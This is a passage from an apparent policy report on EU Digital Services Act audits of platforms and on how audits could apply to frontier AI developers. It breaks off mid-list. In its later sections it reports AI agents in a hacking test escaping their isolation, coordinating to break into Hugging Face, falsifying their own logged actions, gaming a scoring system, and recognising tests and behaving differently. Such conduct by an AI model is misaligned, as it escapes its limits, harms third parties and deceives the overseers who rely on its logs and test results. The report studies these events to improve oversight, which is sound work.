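Stripchat's 2025 audit is the only one that probably missed a violation. The auditor gave the site a positive grade on every duty, while FTI failed Pornhub on its duty to protect minors. The Stripchat audit could still be correct, since the site may have had better safeguards than Pornhub and the Commission's finding against Stripchat is only preliminary.

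The absence of false alarms is very weak evidence that the auditors were accurate, because the Commission announces breaches but rarely declares that a company has complied. It has published no finding on most of the auditors' negative conclusions, including FTI's on how X assesses and mitigates systemic risks.

Only four rows contain an auditor's view, and one of the four is a probable miss. Even if they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of misses would run from about 1% to 81%.

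The Commission's findings are also an imperfect measure of an audit's accuracy. AliExpress plans to appeal, according to the broadcaster DW. Temu disputes the November findings and responded to the fine by saying that the Commission had judged an earlier risk assessment, as Hancock reports in *EU verwarnt Temu erneut wegen des Vertriebs illegaler Produkte*. An audit may therefore cover a different year from the Commission's case. Some cases end without a finding of breach because the company makes binding commitments. TikTok settled the case about its advertising archive this way, as did AliExpress with concerns about advertising and recommender systems, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts commitments offered by AliExpress under the Digital Services Act*.

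### How the Commission caught Temu

Temu may not have published any audit by the time the Commission fined it €200 million on 28 May 2026. KPMG found none in December 2025, and the legal deadline for publishing one was around the end of that month. If Temu met the deadline, its first audit had been public for almost five months by the time of the fine, but the Commission's announcement does not mention one. The case therefore cannot count as an auditor's mistake, but it shows what an auditor would have had to do to find the breach.

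According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu's 2024 risk assessment had three main faults:

- It relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about Temu's own service. An auditor could discover this by reading the assessment and checking its sources, which the audit regulation requires.
- It did not properly examine how recommendations and promotions by influencers could spread illegal products. A careful reader could notice the gap, but would need data from Temu's systems to judge how much it mattered.
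- It seriously underestimated how often customers encounter illegal products. An auditor could hardly establish this from Temu's documents alone.

To investigate the third point, the Commission had an independent testing organisation buy products from Temu. A very high percentage of the chargers it bought failed basic safety tests. Many of the baby toys contained chemicals above the legal limits or had parts that could come off and suffocate a child. Customs and market surveillance authorities supplied further data on unsafe goods. In the first round of audits, the auditors of other platforms documented few tests of this kind.

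The Commission's preliminary findings of November 2026 concern what Temu did about the risk. The law firm Lewis Silkin explains in *European Commission Preliminarily Finds Temu In Breach Of The Digital Services Act* (2026) that Temu had controls, but they were weak. Temu required test reports for only a very small share of products and often did not check the reports it received. It also penalised individual stores, so a trader could continue selling through its other stores. An auditor who checked only whether Temu required test reports and suspended offending stores could conclude that it did both. To find the weaknesses, the auditor would also need to check how many products the controls cover and what traders do after a suspension.

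The EU fined AliExpress €550 million for breaching its duties to assess and mitigate risk. Cyprus Mail's *EU fines AliExpress €550 million over DSA breaches* (2026) reports that the company had not realistically assessed whether it had enough staff to review potentially illegal products. Albert notes that KPMG, which gave no conclusion on these duties in 2024, recommended a clearer policy on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment. Following that advice, though sensible, would not have exposed a shortage of reviewers.

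The Commission also has different priorities from the auditors. In KPMG's ranking of the subjects of the Commission's requests for information, systemic risk came first, followed by recommender systems and advertising. Content moderation, where auditors fail platforms most often, came sixth of nine, and transparency reporting eighth. This difference makes a company's audit grades a poor guide to its risk of a fine, but it could be a useful division of labour if routine audits free the Commission to work on harder questions.

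### What followed Pornhub's two failures

Pornhub's auditor, FTI, gave it a negative conclusion on protecting minors in 2025 and 2026, and the site still refuses to verify every visitor's age. The only immediate legal consequence of a negative conclusion is that the company must reply to the auditor's recommendations; no fine or formal investigation follows automatically. If the company declines the recommendations for reasons the auditor finds unconvincing, as Pornhub did, the auditor can only repeat its conclusion the next year.

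The published audit did not prompt the Commission's investigation of Pornhub, which opened in May 2025. KPMG dates the audit reports it analysed, including Pornhub's, to late November and early December. Regulators receive the reports before the public does, so the audit could have influenced the Commission before publication.

The second failure may still matter if the Commission decides to fine Pornhub. The DSA allows fines for intentional or negligent breaches, and a company that has failed the same duty twice can hardly claim it did not know about the problem. The Commission also considers how long a breach lasted, as it did when calculating Temu's fine.

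Until then, refusing may be cheaper. Suppose age checks would cost a site €20 million a year in lost profit, and the site expects the Commission to take three years to decide, with a 50% chance of a €50 million fine. Refusing would save the site €60 million, against an expected fine of €25 million. A negative audit changes this calculation only if it makes the fine larger, more likely or earlier.

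### Whether platforms act on recommendations

No one appears to have published a count of how many recommendations the platforms have accepted overall. A high acceptance rate could also mislead, because the recommendations refused may be the most important ones, such as those X refused on systemic risk and its advertising archive.

X chose to wait for the Commission's decision, but waiting did not protect it from a fine. The Commission fined the company partly because the archive lacked essential data and was hard to access, though FTI's recommendations may not have covered exactly these faults.

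A company can also accept a recommendation without solving the problem. KPMG found that platforms had taken short-term corrective measures on content moderation, but that evidence of their long-term effectiveness was limited. The next audit should check whether those measures worked and whether the company met its duty under Article 37 to respond to recommendations. In the first round, only the audits of Amazon's store, AliExpress, TikTok and Zalando covered that duty. Omitting it did little harm that year because there were no earlier recommendations, but from the second round onwards it would leave companies' responses unaudited.

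### Why negative conclusions became rarer

Better compliance probably explains part of the fall in negative conclusions between 2024 and 2025. Failures became much rarer on requirements that a company can meet by fixing a template or redesigning a page. For example, failures on the requirement to tell users why the platform restricted their content fell from 26% to 5%. KPMG also found that platforms often introduced improvements midway through an audited period. A breach in part of the year counts as negative, so these improvements may not raise the grade until the following year.

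Some platforms may have become better only at proving that they comply. In its analysis of the first round of audits, KPMG attributed negative conclusions to missing IT controls and incomplete documentation, as well as to actual lapses such as late decisions. A platform that had always treated its users properly could therefore improve its grade by keeping better records.

Auditors may have marked recommender systems more leniently in 2025. The failure rate for each duty was between 13% and 25% in 2024 and zero in 2025. Yet KPMG reports that many platforms still gave too little detail about how their algorithms weigh different factors. The DSA requires platforms to explain the relative importance of the main parameters, so an auditor could have treated a serious gap as a breach. Nine outright failures also disappeared when X changed auditor, without evidence that X had improved, but they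 account for less than one percentage point of the overall fall.

Failures rose on several duties between 2024 and 2025, which suggests that auditors had not become more lenient in general. No platform failed the duty to prioritise notices from trusted flaggers in 2024, but 23% did in 2025. Failures also appeared for the first time on out-of-court disputes. The Commission had not yet published its list of dispute settlement bodies when the first audits took place, so auditors had little to test. Zalando's auditor withheld its conclusion, while some others gave a positive one because the platform had prepared as far as it could, in effect predicting that the process would work.

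More settled benchmarks could explain another part of the fall. KPMG found that many first-round benchmarks were ambiguous or hard to audit. A company with a clear benchmark knows what its auditor will measure. It can also choose an undemanding benchmark and pass without treating anyone better. Separating these explanations would require applying the same criteria to the records from both years, which KPMG could not do from the published grades.

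### What the Commission does with audit reports

The Commission's published cases show little sign that it relies on audit reports. As sources for its Temu decision, it listed Temu's risk assessments and replies to two requests for information, third-party evidence, product tests, and data from customs and market surveillance authorities. It did not present the list as complete, so an audit could have played a part. Bernard (2025) notes in *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA* that the Commission cited TikTok's own risk assessments when it opened an investigation into the company after the Romanian presidential election. In the X case, the company itself seems to have raised the audit in its defence. Albert asks whether FTI's negative findings still inform the open part of that investigation, but the Commission has not answered publicly.

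Audits have their clearest use after the Commission has established a breach. Under Article 75 of the DSA, the company must then submit an action plan that includes an independent audit of the promised measures, names the auditors and describes their method. The Commission can therefore examine the choice of auditor before it accepts the plan, whereas it cannot examine that choice in advance for the annual audit.

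According to ABC Color's *Bruselas acepta el plan de Temu para frenar la venta de productos* (2026), the European Board for Digital Services called the measures Temu proposed "partially adequate" and said the plan lacked detail. The Commission accepted the plan in October 2026 with further instructions. Temu has four months to carry it out and another four to deliver the audit, so the Commission may not receive the audit until June 2027, about three years after it designated Temu. If the auditor makes recommendations, Temu has one month to report how it carried them out. AliExpress had to submit a plan by 20 October 2026, according to PPC Land's *EU fines AliExpress 550 million euros over unsafe product failures* (2026).

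The Commission does not appear to have published an evaluation of the audit regulation. Article 91 of the DSA requires it to evaluate the law as a whole by 17 November 2027, including how well supervision and enforcement work. That evaluation would be a good opportunity to compare the complete audit reports with its own case files, which outsiders cannot see.

### Relying on audits of AI developers

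The DSA provides little evidence that a favourable audit means an AI developer has its most serious risks under control, so the regulator should do some testing of its own. As with the Temu purchases, testers could sign up as ordinary customers, then try to get a model to help with a cyberattack. An auditor may confirm that the developer has a filter against such requests, but the regulator also needs to know how often people get past it.

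The law should also set a deadline for the regulator to respond to the most serious negative conclusions. If an auditor finds that a developer released a model without a required safety test, the regulator could have 30 days to order temporary restrictions, open an investigation or publish its reasons for doing neither. The developer might replace the model several times during a delay as long as the one in Pornhub's case.

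Auditors should label a duty "not yet exercised" when they have examined only the preparations for it. A developer may have a good written procedure for reporting serious incidents, but until an incident occurs, nobody knows whether staff will follow it. The DSA results on trusted flaggers and disputes suggest that failures can appear once people start using a process.

Finally, the regulator should make it possible to measure how reliable the auditors are. In each enforcement decision, it could state what the latest audit concluded about the duty in question. It could also investigate a random sample of duties each year, including some that auditors passed, and publish the cases in which it found no breach. After several years, researchers could estimate how often auditors miss breaches and how often they raise false alarms.

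## How frontier AI risk differs from platform harm

Platform auditors mostly check for everyday problems, such as late replies and missing labels. The dangers that prompt calls for audits of AI developers are rarer, change faster and may cause irreversible harm. A model may also behave differently during a test, and a frank report on it could help criminals. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in shows which of these differences matter in practice.

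### Failures too rare to sample

A large platform handles so many complaints that an auditor can examine a sample of 60 and learn something about the rest. The worst failures of an AI model, such as giving a terrorist group the missing steps for a biological weapon, may never have happened. The auditor then has no past cases to sample and has to rely on tests.

A test without failures proves less than it seems to. Suppose a model fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability that all *n* trials go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time, the auditor solves:

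(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For a small p, ln(1 − p) almost equals −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

An auditor who runs 3,000 trials without a failure can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about one in 1,000, a result statisticians call the rule of three. Ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. Even at one in a million, a model that received ten million dangerous requests a year could fail about ten times.

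Software can run three million short prompts, but long tasks are expensive because someone also has to make sense of the results. Three investigators used about $400,000 worth of AI computing to study about 1,300 very long records of agents' work for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report on the Hugging Face case. At that rate, roughly $300 per record, three million records would cost more than $900 million.

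The trials also have to be independent. Ten thousand rewordings of one question count as far fewer than ten thousand independent trials, because a model that refuses one version will probably refuse most of the others. Agents that can communicate may all fail together, as hundreds did in July 2026.

But a disaster often requires several safeguards to fail at once, and an auditor can test each one separately instead of testing for the disaster itself. Suppose a dangerous request has to get past three independent safeguards, each of which fails once in 100 attempts. All three fail together once in a million attempts, yet the auditor can check each with about 300 trials without a failure, or 900 in total. The calculation doesn't hold if one weakness can defeat all three. OpenAI similarly concluded in its technical report on the break-in that each security objective needs multiple, overlapping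 and independent controls.

AI developers now have another source of evidence in their many near misses. Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). METR has documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants developers to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigation.

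An AI audit law should therefore require the company to keep a log of near misses and the auditor to check that it is complete, for example by comparing it with the company's security alerts. When a test produces no failures, the auditor should publish the number of trials and the failure rate they rule out. Even after 300 trials without a failure, the true rate could be 1%.

### Models that change before the report arrives

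A platform audit covers a whole year, and the public may learn of a failure almost 18 months after it happened. If the most capable AI model typically keeps its lead for seven weeks, about 11 models hold the lead over 18 months. A single developer would replace its best model less often if the lead passed between companies, but an audit could still describe a model that nobody uses any more.

Even an audit timed to a model's release may come too late to catch dangers from the developer's internal use of the model. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, recommends in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that one developer assess the dangers of internal use before it begins on a broad scale.

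A yearly audit still suits the parts of a company that outlast its models, such as the rules on who can halt a release. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear, for instance, which body at Google DeepMind could stop a deployment independently of the company's executives. An auditor can investigate this at any time of year, and the answer will probably still be valid when the next model comes out.

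Brundage and colleagues propose two additions for everything that changes faster: an extra review after a major event, such as a new release or a serious incident, and software that continuously monitors things like changes to a system's settings. Auditors would state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse when those assumptions no longer held. If an auditor had approved a model on the assumption that it had no internet access, the approval would end when the developer gave it a web browser.

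This arrangement depends on the developer reporting changes honestly. It also needs a definition of "major change" that a company cannot avoid by splitting one large update into ten small ones. The law could count all changes since the last review together and let the auditor inspect the update log without notice.

### Tests that a model can recognise

When an auditor creates a test account on a video app, the recommender system normally treats it like any other account. The company could program the system to treat test accounts differently, but someone would have to decide to cheat. An AI model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, even if nobody at the company intended it to.

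*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could distinguish tests from real use. The study showed each model records of conversations and coding tasks, some from tests and some from real use, and asked it to tell them apart. Given one random record of each kind, the models rated the test record as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each family of commercial models, the newest did best.

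The experiment measured recognition only, and the evidence on whether models then change their behaviour is mixed:

- *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic altered the internal workings of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress its remarks about being tested. In some scenarios designed to tempt it, the model then misbehaved more often.
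- *Value Leakage* (2026) reports the opposite intervention. Telling models that a prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the bias that their own values introduced into their answers.
- *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they mention being tested.

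The study by Knecht and colleagues is the best reason to think the problem is smaller than it looks. But it concerns what models say, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, as Li and colleagues note. The other two experiments changed the model or its instructions and found an effect, so an auditor can't assume that a test shows normal behaviour. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developer intends) because the model had mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

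Other regulators have dealt with products that behave differently in tests. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and reduce their pollution only then. The EU now requires tests on the road as well as in the laboratory. An AI auditor could similarly compare test results with a sample of records from real use, with users' personal data removed. These records would show common problems but probably not rare ones, so they can't replace tests.

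The law should also let the auditor examine a model's internal workings, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, because external tests may not reveal whether the model has recognised that it is being tested. The auditor should report how often the model showed signs of this recognition. If the signs are too frequent, it is better for the auditor to report no conclusion than to give an unreliable pass.

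### Findings too dangerous to publish

EY could tell the public exactly what was missing from Google Play's messages without endangering anyone. But the most serious findings of an AI audit would often be unsafe to publish, such as the prompts that made a model help with a nerve agent, or an unpatched vulnerability in the servers that store its weights. The DSA's redaction rules treat such findings as exceptions.

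Many of these secrets can be temporary. OpenAI told the maker of a software tool about a security flaw on 6 July 2026, helped check the repairs, and described it publicly in August. An auditor could likewise publish a security weakness once the company has fixed it. Knowledge of how to make a weapon is different because no repair makes it harmless.

METR's investigation of the break-in shows one way to publish a report when the company can remove parts of it. OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information. METR negotiated wording to mark the gaps and stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Readers can't check this statement themselves, but it comes from METR, which has seen the full text.

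The arrangement also had weaknesses. OpenAI limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' written reasoning, to protect intellectual property rather than public safety. METR admitted that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It stood by its conclusions, but an auditor should not have to consider whether a finding will hurt its chances of being invited back.

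A law could let the regulator settle disputes over redactions and require the auditor to certify the result. The public version should always include the conclusion on each duty, the severity of any failure and the number of findings withheld. Brundage and colleagues would give the complete report to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. The regulator should always receive the complete report when it contains the most dangerous findings, because public pressure cannot make a company fix a problem the public doesn't know about.

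### Harm that a fine cannot undo

Under the DSA, a platform can break a rule, fail its audit, pay a fine and then correct its policy. About three years will probably pass between Temu's designation and the audit of its promised improvements. Unsafe toys sold in the meantime may have seriously harmed the people who bought them, but each toy reaches only one household. A fine cannot retrieve a frontier model's weights once criminals have copied them, or stop an epidemic that someone started with a model's help.

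Frontier AI risk differs from platform harm mainly in the worst cases. Some platform harms, such as a teenager's suicide, are as irreversible as any harm from AI, and most AI failures can be repaired. After the July break-in, for example, Hugging Face replaced stolen credentials and OpenAI rebuilt the affected systems. A law therefore needs special rules only for a short list of dangers.

For risks such as help with biological weapons or the theft of a model, a developer should need a current audit of the relevant safeguards before it releases a model with certain dangerous capabilities or lets thousands of copies work inside the company. This would delay some harmless models, and an auditor's mistake could set a developer back months. Those delays are probably justified for these risks, but they would be hard to justify if the requirement covered every risk in a platform-style assessment.

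The auditor should also test whether the company can stop an activity quickly. Since the break-in, OpenAI has set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging worrying behaviour. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An auditor could trigger a harmless alarm at three in the morning and measure how long the pause takes.

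### What AI developers and platforms have in common

Despite these differences, an auditor would face many of the same problems at an AI developer as at a platform. "Adequate" safeguards are as hard to define as the DSA's "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures, and in both cases the company writes the first assessment of its own risks. At OpenAI, an internal group of safety leaders judges whether safeguards are adequate and advises the company's leadership, while a board committee oversees the work. An auditor can inspect the minutes and ask whether the leadership followed the advice, much as a DSA auditor examines a platform's compliance officers and management.

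Outside reviewers of frontier AI depend just as heavily on the company's data. OpenAI set the dates that METR would investigate and first gave it about 285 records of agents' work. After METR pointed out that the data was incomplete, OpenAI supplied a partly overlapping set of 1,196 records, and METR substantially revised its report. METR could not run the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems itself, and the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was outside the agreed scope. METR praised OpenAI's cooperation, which was clearly better than what FTI received from X, but both companies decided what the outsiders would see.

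METR depended on OpenAI more than a platform auditor depends on the platform. The records were so long that METR had to analyse them with AI agents, and it used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. METR did not notice errors in the analysis for some time, and could not rule out that the model had misled it. An auditor should at least repeat part of the analysis with another company's model.

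The two fields are probably most alike in their internal controls. Accountants have long experience with factual questions such as whether a company monitors a system, limits access to it and tells staff whom to call in an emergency. The events of July 2026 show that an auditor could have learned a lot by asking these questions.

### The Hugging Face break-in

To measure the full hacking abilities of several models, OpenAI lowered their safeguards and ran them in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other. METR found that about 1,200 agents nevertheless communicated, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. They broke into parts of its production systems between 11 and 13 July. Most were copies of a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release.

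OpenAI had several warnings:

- On 20 April, agents wrote a file to a shared internal service for the first time, as far as OpenAI knows. They later used the service to exchange messages.
- In late May, an internal team noticed agents using the improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that stopping it was not necessary.
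- On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of the shared service. OpenAI made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July.
- On 8 July, agents reached the internet again.

Another alarm, on 19 July, finally led OpenAI to stop the tests. By then Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders who handled the problem on 5 July did not know how important the agents' communication was, although an internal team had seen some of it in May.

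The case fits some of the five differences better than others. Timing mattered most, because OpenAI began training the research model during May and June and the attack was over by mid-July, well within a single audit year. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation, but near misses preceded it. The agents knew they were in a test and behaved worse, because they were trying to trick the scoring system. Secrecy was less of an obstacle, since OpenAI published a detailed account within seven weeks of the attack. Most of the known damage was repairable.

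### What an annual audit could have found

OpenAI's report describes a number of weaknesses that existed before the attack. A yearly audit would have had a good chance of finding some of them:

| Weakness | Could an annual audit have found it? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's monitoring of models' written reasoning focused on internal coding, not research tests | Yes, by comparing a list of activities with a list of monitors |
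| Supposedly isolated agents shared a service that could reach the internet | Yes, if the audit covered test environments |
| Responsibility for stopping and restarting tests was unclear | Yes, by reading the procedures and running a drill |
| No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test | Yes, by asking how staff checked the tasks |
| Training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating | Perhaps, by sampling training records |
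| The warning from May did not reach the leaders who needed it | Only if the auditor was there at the time |
| The software contained unknown security flaws | Probably not, without a separate security test |
| Hundreds of agents would cooperate in an attack | Probably not |

The monitoring gap may have been the most important. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be too optimistic, because the company made it after improving its monitors with hindsight. But even without foreseeing the attack, an auditor could have asked why OpenAI focused its monitoring on employees' coding assistants when the models with the fewest safeguards were elsewhere.

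The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents stuck on problems that may have been impossible looked for another way to pass. An auditor who asked whether every task had a solution could have found the flaw, although few auditors would have recognised it as a security risk.

All the "yes" answers also benefit from hindsight, because a large developer has many internal services and an auditor might have examined a dozen others instead. The table also assumes an audit of the whole company. If the auditor had tested only the products OpenAI sells, it would have seen much better behaviour. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to compromise its infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software OpenAI uses for customers. A law that applied only to services with many users,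 like the DSA, would not have covered the research model.

Events are much harder to catch than permanent weaknesses. If an auditor inspects this part of the company on one random day each year, the chance that the visit falls between the first known sign on 20 April and the break-in on 11 July is 82 in 365, or 22%. The chance falls to 13% if the period starts on 26 May, around the time staff first noticed something. A longer audit would eventually find the records from May, but probably after the attack.

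An audit would also have needed to set a short deadline for fixing the weakness. EY gave Google about six months to correct its messages to users. If an auditor had reported OpenAI's monitoring gap in February 2026 with the same deadline, the company could have been on schedule and still had no monitor running in July. Recommendations about severe risks need deadlines of days or weeks, and the company should stop the activity if it can't meet them.

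The two reports also disagree about whether agents tampered with logs, which an auditor would normally trust. METR found at least 96 records, about 7% of its dataset, in which agents had falsified some of their own recorded actions. It described these as small and obvious experiments but could not exclude more subtle ones. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR and OpenAI may mean different logs, and METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication. An auditor would have to resolve the contradiction before relying on either set of logs, ideally by comparing them with a copy stored where the agents could not change it.

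## European law: ChatGPT under the platform audit and the AI Act's own rules

OpenAI is subject to two EU laws on systemic risk, which use the term differently. The DSA's strictest rules, which require a yearly audit, apply to ChatGPT because it has so many users. The AI Act applies to the models behind ChatGPT because of what they can do. It relies on the company's own assessments, some outside testing, and supervision by the European Commission.

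### Which part of ChatGPT the DSA covers

The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service". It can search the web when answering prompts, which makes it an online search engine under the DSA. OpenAI declared 159.1 million monthly EU users of the search function. According to PYMNTS, an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company's EU figures exclude all other uses. Jahangir (2025), in *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA. What Does That Mean?*, gives an earlier figure of 120.4 million, so search use grew by about a third between the two declarations.

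On 6 November 2026 the European Commission still listed the text of its decision as "not yet available", so outsiders disagree about how much of ChatGPT the designation covers.

On the narrow reading, the DSA covers ChatGPT answers that draw on a web search but not ordinary conversation. For example, according to The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine*, which relies on reporting by Politico, a request for the names of local election candidates should fall under the DSA, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not. Christel Schaldemose, who helped negotiate the DSA for the European Parliament, fears that its strongest rules do not cover emotional dependency and manipulative design.

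Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, suggest that a broader reading is possible. Article 34 requires a company to assess risks from its service and its "related systems", and they think the chat function could count as one. In its announcement, the Commission also claims the power to investigate "any related system".

Earlier designations give the narrow reading some support. The Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and WhatsApp for its public channels, and left private messaging out of both. But WhatsApp's private messages are separate from its public channels, while a single ChatGPT conversation can move in and out of web search, probably with the same model writing every answer. An auditor could hardly judge the search answers without examining the model and its safeguards. It is harder to say whether conversations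 that never involve a search also count.

The answer affects what the auditor samples. Suppose a 15-year-old asks ChatGPT for diet advice, gets a response with links, and then talks to it about her weight for two hours without another search. An auditor who samples only responses with links would see a harmless list of websites and miss the two-hour conversation.

### A search engine has fewer duties to audit

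The DSA gives online platforms several duties that search engines do not have. Article 28, on protecting minors, and Article 26, on labelling advertisements, bind only platforms. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) presents both as applying to the three newly designated services, which is right for Reddit and Roblox but doubtful for ChatGPT. The duties to process reports of illegal content and to explain restrictions apply to hosting services, which store material for their users.

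Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue in *Between search and platform* that search engines are hosting services and that ChatGPT is a hybrid of search engine and platform. If the Commission accepted this, an auditor would have many more duties to check. But The Next Web points out a disadvantage of the platform label. A platform has limited liability for content other people upload, and OpenAI could have argued its model's answers deserve the same protection.

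ChatGPT's audit will therefore include less of the work that DSA auditors do best, such as counting late replies and missing information. Auditors can still check the transparency reports, the advertising archive and researchers' access to data. Most of the important questions will fall under Articles 34 and 35, where auditors have seldom failed anyone. The Commission's guidelines on minors can inform the audit but do not bind ChatGPT directly, because they interpret Article 28.

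### When the first audit is due

The dates below are calculated from the time limits in Article 3(3) of the European Commission's audit regulation and Article 42(4) of the DSA, quoted in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. They assume that OpenAI received its notification on 31 August 2026 and that everyone uses all the time the law allows.

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| The added duties apply and the audited period begins | Four months after notification | About 31 December 2026 |
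| The auditor completes its report | One year after the period begins | About 31 December 2027 |
| OpenAI publishes the report | Three months after receiving it | About 31 March 2028 |

The first date falls around New Year, which is probably why PPC Land gives the end of December as the deadline and the Commission gives January. If the notification arrived a few days later, all three dates would be later by the same number of days.

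The public may thus wait 19 months after the designation for the first audit. The audited period will be shorter than a year, because the auditor has to finish its work within that year. If the auditor needs three months after the period ends, the first audit will cover January to September 2027.

OpenAI must complete its first DSA risk assessment by the time the added duties apply. It must send the results to the regulators without undue delay, but under Article 42(4) it can wait for the audit before publishing them.

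### What the audit would reach

The auditor will start from OpenAI's assessment of systemic risks, as the DSA defines them. The Commission's announcement mentions illegal content, minors, physical and mental well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security. For an election, the auditor could ask whether OpenAI measured how often ChatGPT gives a wrong voting date, in Maltese as well as English, and what it changed as a result.

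Vermeulen and Lemoine add media pluralism, which Article 34 explicitly names. When ChatGPT summarises a news article, fewer people may visit the newspaper's website, so the assessment should cover how the service chooses and cites its sources. They also expect it to cover advertising, which OpenAI introduced in Europe in August 2026. PPC Land reports that the company initially chose advertisements by the topic of the conversation and the user's general location and device type. A person who asks about debt might see an advertisement for a loan, and an auditor could check whether OpenAI considered this risk before launch.

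Designation also gives outside researchers a right to data. Approved researchers can request internal data about systemic risks, and others can use the service's publicly accessible data. Either group may find problems that the auditor did not look for.

### What it would miss

The DSA regulates ChatGPT as a service, so the audit covers the underlying model only where it affects users. An auditor might examine training data to find out why ChatGPT favours certain news sources, but would have no clear reason to check how OpenAI supervised the training run or protected the model's weights. The audit excludes models that only employees use. It also excludes models that OpenAI sells to other companies, unless they are also part of ChatGPT.

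Weapons are a borderline case. If ChatGPT gives a user instructions for building a bomb, they may be illegal content or a threat to public security, so the DSA auditor can check whether the service's filters work. The auditor does not have to establish what the model could do for a skilled attacker who got past the filters, or for a thief who stole the weights. A developer needs to know this before release, but the DSA audit looks back at a service already in use.

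### Generative AI on the platforms already audited

The Commission has treated generative AI as a DSA matter since at least March 2024, when it asked eight services, including Bing, Google Search, Facebook and X, how they handled invented answers and deepfakes. According to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform*, the Commission later said large AI models could fall under the DSA if they were part of a service it had already designated.

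The platforms' risk assessments now discuss the subject in some detail. Scott and Jahangir describe how four companies treated it in 2026:

- Google added the risk that people use AI when thinking about suicide or self-harm, and the risk of unhealthy relationships with chatbots.
- X acknowledged that AI makes it cheaper to produce "synthetic intimate imagery", but mostly discussed images that people make elsewhere and post on X.
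- TikTok counted 75.7 million videos that it had labelled as AI-generated in a year, about 70% of them automatically. It did not make clear whether this was all the AI-generated content on the service.
- AliExpress wrote that generative AI had made fake reviews harder to distinguish from real ones.

Google's entry weakens the case for reading ChatGPT's designation narrowly. Google's chatbot, Gemini, is not on the Commission's list, yet Google considers unhealthy relationships with chatbots a risk under the DSA. An auditor who consults other companies' assessments could ask OpenAI why it had left out the same risk.

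X's risk assessment shows why the auditor has to compare the assessment with the product. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation that covers sexual images people made with Grok, the chatbot built into X, without the consent of those shown. An assessment that looks mainly at images from elsewhere misses those made with Grok. The auditor could test Grok directly with photographs of consenting adults.

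The auditors have published much less about these systems than the companies have. BDO, which audited X, gave no verdict on the systemic-risk duties that would have covered Grok. EY reached no conclusion on Facebook's risk assessment in 2024, before Meta had brought its AI assistant to Europe. If OpenAI's auditor copied EY's disclaimer about YouTube's algorithms, the audit would exclude almost everything ChatGPT does.

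OpenAI's auditor will therefore find few methods to copy. Mathias Vermeulen told Politico, as PYMNTS reports, that OpenAI could not simply reuse its current safety work. The auditor can't simply reuse it either, because OpenAI's tests for weapons or hacking provide little information about ChatGPT's effects on elections or loneliness.

### The AI Act's duties for the most capable models

The AI Act adds duties for general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". A model falls into the category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that they do when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Engineers usually estimate this number by multiplying a model's parameters (its adjustable values) by the pieces of text it trained on, and the result by six. A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion pieces of text, would need:

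6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

It would exceed the threshold before it had a single user. The AI Act thus has the kind of trigger that the DSA lacks.

Article 55 gives the developer of such a model four duties:

- Evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including attempts to make it misbehave, and document the results.
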